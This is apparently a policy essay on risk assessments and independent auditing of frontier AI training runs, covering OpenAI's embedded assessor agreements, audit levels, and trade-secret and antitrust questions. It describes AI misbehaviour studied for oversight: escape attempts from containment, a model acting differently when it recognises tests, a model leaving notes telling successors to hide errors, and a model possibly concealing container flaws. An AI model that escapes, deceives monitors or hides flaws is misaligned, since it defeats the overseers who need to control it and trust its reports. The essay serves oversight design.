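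Apollo Research's planned assessment of OpenAI, described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is a good example to follow for the claims in a risk assessment. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke this, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A claim about any one of these could be false while the others hold, so a single overall verdict would not show which one had failed.

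A risk assessment needs a separate box for dissent because managers can otherwise leave it out. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the summer's break-ins to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on time. The account comes from anonymous employees and messages that the reporters saw. With a dissent box, the executives could have made the same decision, but they would have had to sign a document containing the warning.

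The last box matters because a lab's rules may not show who made a given decision. For example, *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Google DeepMind's rule that one or more of three councils, listed with "and/or", will approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

Here are two entries for the invented run, with made-up results.

| Part | Containment, 28 May 2027 | Misaligned behaviour in internal use, 29 June 2027 |
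|---|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 June to 31 August, no agent will reach a system outside the cluster without setting off an alert | From 1 July to 29 September, the model will not alter code that trains or monitors later models |
| Evidence | Testers and earlier models made 3,000 escape attempts; none succeeded, and the monitor flagged 95% | The model made unauthorised changes in 1% of tests that it did not seem to recognise; the monitor caught 372 of 400 replayed cases |
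| Confidence | Up to a 10% chance that the claim is false | 95% confident if the model can only read this code; not supportable if it can change it |
| Unresolved problems | No tests on tasks longer than a day; head of security to finish them by 15 June | The model recognised 60% of the tests; head of evaluations to compare results with real use by 31 July |
| Dissent | A network engineer wanted ten times as many attempts first | Two safety researchers wanted to delay all internal use until the monitor caught 99% |
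| Decision and decider | Start on 1 June with tasks under a day; any outside contact stops all reinforcement learning. Approved by the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto | Allow use from 1 July, with read-only access to this code. Same three people; they overruled the dissent because staff can reverse changes to other code |

The 10 per cent in the first entry comes from this calculation. After 3,000 attempts without a success, a tester can be 95 per cent sure that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attempts would succeed. Suppose reinforcement learning involves 20 million practice tasks and 1 in 10,000 leads to a serious escape attempt. That makes 2,000 attempts and up to about two expected escapes. If the monitor misses 5 per cent of escapes, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is up to about 0.1, or up to roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one.

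The calculation assumes that the new model is no better at escaping than the testers were, and that an agent clever enough to escape is no better at avoiding the monitor. Both assumptions are doubtful, and readers can see this because the developer wrote them down. The engineer's objection was also reasonable, since 30,000 attempts without a success would have reduced the limit to 1 per cent.

The second calculation changed the decision. If staff gave the model 400 tasks a day involving the sensitive code, it would make four unauthorised changes a day at the 1 per cent rate. The monitor would miss 7 per cent of them, and human reviewers might miss a tenth of those. Over 90 days, two or three unauthorised changes would get through to the code that trains or monitors the next model. A developer that had written "the risk is low, given monitoring and human review" could easily have allowed this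 use.

### How assessments go wrong

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the invented example, the model's written reasoning showed that it recognised 6,000 of 10,000 test tasks as tests. It made unauthorised changes in six of those and in 40 of the other 4,000. The overall rate is 0.46 per cent, but the rate in the tests it apparently took for real work is 1 per cent. Even the higher figure may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

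OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) treated deliberate underperformance as a research topic because the company did not yet have mature tests for it. Its 2026 guidelines go further and ask developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to block the run if the rate exceeds a limit. A limit of 20 per cent would have blocked the invented model and required the developer to build more realistic tests. Evidence from real use is the best check. If the rate of unauthorised changes in July turned out to be 3 per cent, the developer should withdraw the June assessment and say so.

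Managers can evade a limit by changing it after they see the result. They could raise the 20 per cent to 70 per cent and explain, perhaps sincerely, that the first figure was too cautious. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so its decision can be stricter or more lenient than its test results suggest. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk doesn't rise. A developer will sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, such as a faulty test. It should record the threshold and the date before testing and, if the threshold changes, publish the result against both the old and the new one.

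A common measure would leave less room for this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

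Vague severity levels cause a less obvious problem, because readers interpret them differently. When OpenAI brought back an internal model that had misbehaved, it replayed some of the earlier incidents to test new safeguards. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more than before and that the cases they missed were "low-severity". In one of these, the model had tried and failed to connect to other employees' computing environments for no good reason. The label is defensible because no harm followed, but someone worried about models exceeding their authority would rate the attempt higher. Readers can disagree with the label because OpenAI described the cases, and they would have no basis for doing so if a developer published only the label.

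A number can still be vague, as xAI's pass mark for honesty shows. For each risk level, the assessment should state what harm it refers to, over what period, and compared with what. A reviewer can challenge a specific claim such as "less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death during three months of internal use".

Finally, the model being assessed may help produce the evidence. Developers increasingly need AI for this work because no human team could read every transcript. OpenAI has a separate model watching each frontier model in training, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that such a monitor caught the September escape, which is evidence that the method can work. Using AI this way is riskier when the monitor comes from the same family as the model it watches and shares its faults, or when the developer asks its strongest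 model to look for holes in its own container.

A model that wanted to escape its container would have a reason to hide any holes it found. The developer can test for this by planting holes that only a few staff know about. If the model reports 12 of 20 planted holes while an older, weaker model reports 17, the developer should doubt the stronger model's report that the rest of the container is sound, and find out why it reported fewer.

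## Setting up an independent review

A developer that tests its own model, sometimes with help from its other models, needs someone outside the project to look for what it missed. Until recently, outsiders mostly did this shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have examined early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined risks including deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

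The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those failures arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of a model. The group proposes embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the developer for a period with access to models, data and staff.

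### Levels of assurance

The term "independently reviewed" can cover very different kinds of review. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company gives them | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier developers |
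| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted while covering the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

Even after an AAL-2 audit, the company could therefore still have hidden something important. The proposal calls for auditors to examine whole companies, because a safe-looking model can still cause harm through poor security or management. It also calls for conclusions to lapse when their assumptions fail. In the invented project, a containment review that assumed tasks of less than a day would lapse as soon as the developer set longer ones.

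Several contributors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would do some of these audits, so their support for more auditing is unsurprising. The proposed levels are still useful for judging what those organisations have since agreed to.

### The four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro, the company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

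| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Relevant training code and data, reinforcement learning records, saved versions of models | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
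| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work as it goes on |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The pilot will produce two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. The worry about subversion has some basis. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had begun leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

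OpenAI chose the run, though METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it is closer to consultancy than to review.

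He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI had raised this question itself in September, when it wanted outsiders to ask whether teams had met the conditions of their safety cases, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The omission is serious because staff can ignore a safety case that is sound on paper.

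### Who appoints the reviewers

Managers can appoint reviewers quickly and usually know who is competent, but they can choose people who are likely to agree with them. A board committee is further from the project, though it may depend on the same managers for advice. A government body would be the most independent, but it would need enough specialists to choose well.

An official register of auditors, like the one California plans, keeps out unqualified firms but still lets a company choose a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent this. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

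OpenAI selected its four assessors, and it must also approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is sensible for people who will work near valuable weights, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic. This power would be harder to abuse if the company had to give the board its reasons for each rejection and the final report included the number of rejections.

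The reviewers also need the right mix of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. The collider reviews suggest also including someone from outside the field.

For the invented project, the board could appoint a panel of eight: two people who have run reinforcement learning, two security specialists, a biosecurity specialist, an expert in how models behave during testing, an engineer from aviation or nuclear power, and a member of the public with experience of such panels.

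### Who pays

Developers have the money, so it is reasonable for them, rather than taxpayers, to pay for audits of their projects. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which prevents the most blatant abuse, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract after a critical report.

Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI still decides whether Transluce gets any further access, and the two intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Dependence on access can create a conflict of interest even without payment, because an evaluator that offends a developer may lose the chance to study its best models, and with it much of the work that attracts staff and donors.

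Donations let reviewers avoid company money but seem hard to raise. Apollo Research reported in its *18 Month Update* (2024) that it had hired five more full-time staff in six months. It was still looking for recurring donations of at least $1 million, and its leaders spent much of their time on fundraising. That information is nearly two years old, and Apollo has since won larger assignments, but figures on this sector's funding are scarce.

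Recent teams give a rough idea of the capacity for independent review. METR and Redwood Research sent one person each to test OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, and three people investigated the Hugging Face break-in. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord wanted four teams as large as Apollo's, together they would need 144 embedded assessors. Ten organisations hiring at Apollo's 2024 rate would take almost a year and a half to recruit them, even if nobody left.

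Evaluators would be competing for staff with the companies they assess. Sometimes a developer may want to buy the evaluator itself. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a developer has a conflict of interest and should disclose it.

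A shared fund would weaken the link between paying reviewers and choosing them. If the six companies each paid $15 million a year, the amount in the invented project's budget for outside review, the fund would receive $90 million a year. An independent body could then assign reviewers without asking the companies whom they preferred. The companies would have to agree to this, or a legislature would have to impose it. Meanwhile, a developer could sign a multi-year contract with a reviewer that it can't cancel over an unwelcome finding, and publish the fee.

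### What the reviewers may see

With a narrow scope, reviewers know what to look for, the company can prepare the data, and fewer secrets are at risk. AI companies worry that outside staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, which reproduces a Reuters report. In the summer pilot it describes, the two researchers always had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

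Broad access is better for finding problems that nobody thought to list. METR wrote in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses that standard to criticise the November agreements, and discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The criticism is fair about access, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

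Refusals to share information are the hardest part of a review to regulate. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But a document can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact. If the assessor can't read the document, it can't tell which one caused the refusal.

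*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, as a partial solution, showing the most sensitive material on site to a few of the auditors under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another partial solution comes from Transluce, which will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a small reason not to refuse requests, and no outside body has to enforce the arrangement.

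Reviewers who work inside a company also have to consider how they appear to the model. In August 2026 Transluce found that models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. An embedded assessor using a company device may give that impression, so assessors should repeat some of their tests while posing as ordinary users.

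### Whom they may speak to

Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is no more useful than giving them none. Employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which warnings nobody followed up. But they can also be mistaken or have a grievance, and a conversation is harder to check than a document.

Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read staff messages on Slack.

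OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. They can also ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Apollo's agreement calls this confirmation attestation. Apollo needs it before publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it also means an employee's account of a serious failure may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

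Employees may have become more cautious since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property.

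The three dismissed researchers published an open letter on 8 October. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning outside assessors. The next day OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It also said that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

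Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its employees now have a reason to tell assessors as little as possible. A developer could reduce staff's fear of speaking by publishing a rule, before the review starts, that they may discuss anything within the review's terms of reference without asking a manager first. Reviewers should be able to interview staff privately and leave names out of their report, and staff should be able to approach them directly.

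### How long they have

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and admitted that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

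More time would help, but assessors would still need AI. Suppose six assessors spent four months reading transcripts from the invented run. At six transcripts an hour and 40 hours a week, they would cover about 24,500 of the 20 million practice tasks, or 0.12 per cent. If 1 task in 10,000 led to a serious escape attempt, a random sample of that size would contain two or three on average, with about a 9 per cent chance of containing none. The assessors would need software to pick out suspicious transcripts, and would have to test it by planting known examples.

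Long stays can also make reviewers less independent. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends at staff drinks and find it difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A review team could stay for the whole project if half its members were replaced midway and none could take a job with the developer for a period afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

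The panel in this invented example should start by mid-January 2027, six weeks before the main run, and continue until the closing report in December. It could then see the plans before they became expensive to change and check whether the developer had kept to them.

### Whether they can delay a run

Most reviewers can only advise. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms mention no power to delay training. Advisory review costs the company little and lets reviewers speak freely, since nobody loses money when they raise a doubt. But a project can easily ignore advice unless someone outside it controls the money, as with the Kansas livestock laboratory.

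At the other extreme, reviewers could have a veto. This would give them real influence, but approving a run would make them partly responsible for it, so they might be reluctant to find fault with it later. The developer would also have a strong reason to keep strict reviewers off the panel.

A limited hold would avoid much of this. The hypothetical panel could stop a run for up to three days, during which the board would have to decide whether to continue and give its reasons in writing. If the developer found no other use for the chips, a three-day hold would cost $21.6 million during the main run and about $13 million during reinforcement learning. These sums are similar to the project's total spending on outside review, $15 million, so the panel would need a good reason to call a hold, and the developer should budget for one or two in its contingency.

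Planned stops cause less delay than unplanned ones. For example, the developer could schedule reinforcement learning for 1 June and agree not to start until the board has the panel's opinion on containment. If the reviewers have been testing containment since April, waiting for their opinion might not delay the start.

### Who controls publication

A developer that controls publication can protect secrets and keep attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, but it can also suppress the review. Reviewers with full control might accidentally publish something dangerous, and few companies would give them access. Most arrangements therefore let the reviewers write the report and the company request redactions.

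The terms for disclosing redactions have improved quickly. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose that it had done so. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. A reader who learns that OpenAI removed the main evidence for a finding can at least treat that finding with caution.

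One restriction on Transluce is much harder to justify. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. The board committee will receive the full findings, while the public will learn nothing about the models that customers cannot test. Transluce could have reported, for example, that OpenAI's tests missed a type of deception in an unreleased system, without naming the model or describing its abilities.

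Companies also want time to fix problems before publication, and OpenAI included this in its September principles. A fixed period is better than an open-ended one, because a company could otherwise delay an awkward report by prolonging the repairs.

### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies so that others could verify a slowdown. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access".

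The November agreements fall short of that pledge. OpenAI's employees don't normally need permission to speak to one another, and they can read Slack. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thinks OpenAI is quietly retreating from an awkward promise. Balesni says that in the week he left, he asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

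Unlike the dismissed researchers, Mowshowitz has no dispute with the company, but he also concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's. He still welcomes the assessments, because he considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable. OpenAI told the American public broadcaster NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This would be a reasonable reply if Altman hadn't already promised more. The planned follow-up with Transluce, which should last about eight weeks with broader access, will be an early test of whether OpenAI is serious about deepening these relationships.

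These arrangements seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The assessors will see a good deal of confidential material, but each is answering a narrow question and nobody is looking at the whole company.

Anthropic's commitment is harder to assess. After OpenAI's announcement, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* attributed the idea to Anthropic and described OpenAI as apparently the first company to act on it. This suggests that Anthropic had not announced a comparable arrangement by mid-November, though the evidence is a single second-hand remark. Anthropic has let outsiders in for narrower jobs, such as Rein's three weeks of attacks on its monitoring. But nobody can rely on a promise to give evaluators free access throughout the company until it includes a start date and named evaluators.

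### Publishing the review

Transluce plans to document the conditions it works under using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for independent reviews. A standard format lets readers compare reviews and notice when one leaves something out. The published review should have six parts, which the table illustrates with entries for the invented run.

| Part | What to publish | Invented entry |
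|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | The questions, models and dates, and who set them | Is the containment claim of 28 May sound, and did staff follow the conditions for internal use? Set by the board committee, 15 January 2027 |
| Members and interests | Names, employers, fees, past work for the developer, and rejected candidates | Eight members and a hired testing team, for $15 million; one member left the developer in 2024; the developer rejected one candidate on security grounds |
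| Findings | Each result with its evidence and the panel's confidence | The testing team made 1,000 escape attempts by methods the developer had not tried; two succeeded |
| Developer's response | What it changed, when, and whether the reviewers checked | It closed both routes on 24 June; the team repeated the attempts on 2 July and neither worked |
| Dissent | Members' objections in their own words | One member wanted reinforcement learning to stop until the team had made 10,000 more attempts |
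| Not examined | What the panel asked for, why it didn't get it, and which conclusions this weakens | Staff messages about the internal-use decision of 29 June, which the developer withheld as confidential |

The findings need enough detail for readers to see how they affect the developer's claims. The invented developer had put the chance of an unnoticed escape at up to 10 per cent, assuming that fewer than 1 in 1,000 serious attempts would succeed. Two successes in 1,000 attempts suggest a rate of about 1 in 500. With 2,000 attempts expected and a monitor that misses 5 per cent of escapes, the chance of an unnoticed escape rises to about 18 per cent. At the 95 per cent confidence level the developer used, the upper limit would be about 47 per cent. A summary that said only that the panel found two weaknesses and the developer fixed them would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that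 the original estimate had been far too confident.

The developer's response should be separate from the findings, so that the developer can correct factual errors without rewriting the conclusions. The response should say what the developer will do about each finding, or why it will do nothing. METR and Redwood's summary of the summer pilot said that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, which is more useful than leaving readers to assume someone had.

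The last part of the review, a statement of what the panel couldn't establish, is the easiest to omit because neither side likes admitting to the gaps. In the invented case, the panel can confirm that the model had read-only access to the sensitive code from 1 July, as the decision required. Without the withheld messages, it can't tell whether managers overruled their two safety researchers on the evidence or because the release date was three months away. If the report didn't mention those messages, readers would probably assume that the panel had looked into the decision and found nothing wrong.

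## Trade secrets and competition

Developers often say they don't disclose details of a training project because rivals would benefit. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets, and under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold material that would expose intellectual property. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than others, because a rival can do far more with a training method than with a start date.

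### What the law protects

A trade secret is information that a company has kept secret and that gives it an advantage because competitors don't know it. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) explains that specific information, such as a recipe, qualifies more easily than a general description because a competitor can copy it directly. Information doesn't qualify just because a company wants to hide it. For example, an embarrassing test result may hurt sales, but a rival usually can't use it to build a better model.

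In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that takes them may have to pay. But it found that Monsanto had no claim over pesticide data it submitted to the government after a change in the law warned that officials might use or disclose them. A government is therefore less likely to owe compensation if it announces a reporting duty before a project begins.

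### Which facts a rival could use

The last column of this table gives rough judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how long such secrets keep their value.

| Item | What a rival could do with it | What outsiders can already infer | When it loses most of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Guess the developer's prices and need for money | A wide range, from chips and pay | When the project ends |
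| Compute | Judge the scale of the project and match it | An estimate, from the cluster and the length of the run | At release |
| Dates | Time its own launch | Sometimes a rough date, from new data centres | At release |
| Data sources | Buy the same licences or copy the mixture | Broad types, from the model's answers and announced deals | Quickly for broad types; a year or more for the exact mixture |
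| Architecture | Copy a design that makes the model cheaper or better | Some features, from its speed and price | When others publish or rediscover it, perhaps within a year |
| Training methods | Skip experiments | Little, except from staff who change jobs | From a few months to more than a year |
| Safety results | Advertise that its own model did better | Many results, by testing the released model | Little commercial value to lose |

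Training methods have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. The hypothetical developer spends $1.3 billion on experiments and abandoned runs, so a rival that could skip a tenth of that work by reading the developer's methods would save $130 million. Learning that the project cost $3.2 billion would not save the rival anything.

Competitors can quickly match even valuable secret methods. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1 to reason, but DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, about four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but o1 had shown that the approach worked. A company cannot hide that valuable information once it sells the product.

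The case for keeping compute and cost secret is weaker, because outsiders estimate them anyway and Anthropic's prospectus already shows rivals its company-wide spending. Since the FLOP total and the number of training tokens together reveal the model's size, a developer could reasonably publish the FLOP total and give the token count only to officials.

Dates lose their value as secrets when the model is released, so a developer can publish them then. The case for secrecy is weakest for safety results, unless a result reveals an ability the developer hasn't announced or shows someone how to cause harm.

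### What developers have published

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters), its architecture and the mixture of its training data. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety but didn't say which items it withheld for which reason.

Later that year, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began to score such choices in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are general models that others can adapt for many uses, and their developers can earn up to 100 points for disclosing how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the top scores among the ten companies in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54.

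The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. The fall probably overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised the indicators, made several harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. IBM scored 95 in that edition, ten points above the previous year's leader. Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's.

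Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. IBM's transparency score shows that a company can publish a lot and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers, which have more expensive methods to protect.

### The cost of reporting alone

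Suppose four similar developers each have a useful training method. Publishing its method would cost a developer $60 million in lost advantage and save each rival $40 million in experiments. A developer that published alone would lose $60 million. If all four published, each would lose $60 million but save $120 million from the other three methods, for a net gain of $60 million.

A voluntary agreement would still be fragile, because a developer that kept its method secret while the others published would gain the full $120 million. A legal duty removes that option. But a leading company that stood to lose $200 million by publishing would be $80 million worse off even under a uniform rule. Leaders therefore have a reason to oppose rules that smaller rivals support. Companies the law does not cover could also read the reports without publishing anything.

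Publishing safety results can also put a developer at a disadvantage, even though rivals can't copy them. A developer that reports two successful escapes in 3,000 attempts may look more dangerous than a competitor that never tested its containment. If every developer had to report its methods, number of attempts and failures, readers could see that the competitor had no results because it had done no tests.

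### When rivals agree

Companies could try to solve this problem by agreement, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

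The lawsuit relies mainly on the public statements of 12 September, when the other companies' leaders responded favourably to Amodei's essay. It also cites a July statement, signed by senior staff at several companies, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals agreeing to do so. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case on 16 November. This procedural decision doesn't show whether an illegal agreement existed.

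Amodei had already suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or new legislation to start building confidence (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Both could be right, because a company can publish its own test results without an exemption, but privately discussing when each company will train its next model is much riskier.

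In 2023, American competition agencies withdrew their guidance on how companies could exchange price and cost data. The guidance was written for health care but used more widely. The agencies had considered an exchange fairly safe if a third party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old and at least five companies contributed. Those conditions are still a sensible starting point for AI, because old, combined figures are much less useful for coordinating future plans.

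A reporting law avoids much of the difficulty, since a company that files a report required by statute hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. Officials who receive the reports would also have to be careful, because passing the invented developer's December notice to its competitors would reveal its training dates and expected compute eleven weeks before the run.

### Lawsuits over data

Developers also have reason to keep quiet about data because copyright owners may sue. On 2 December 2026, a federal appeals court declined to revisit its ruling against Ross, a defunct legal research company. The courts found that Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training an AI system on notes from the legal database Westlaw (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). In another case, a California judge held that Meta could fairly train on 13 authors' work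 without their consent. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked him for permission to appeal because courts had already disagreed on the question.

Because copyright law on AI training is unsettled, a developer can't be sure that naming a data source won't lead to a lawsuit. But fear of a lawsuit doesn't make the source a trade secret, since the value of hiding it comes from keeping copyright owners uninformed rather than competitors. A rule that let companies redact data sources as trade secrets could therefore protect them from claims unrelated to competition.

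General summaries don't expose a developer very much. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that xAI's model Grok learned from her drawings. She might learn a dataset's source and when the developer collected it from the summary California requires, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

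### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013, a law separate from SB 53, has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary covers where the data came from, how much there was, how the developer processed it, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted material. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022. It has no exception for trade secrets and, according to LawAI, doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be.

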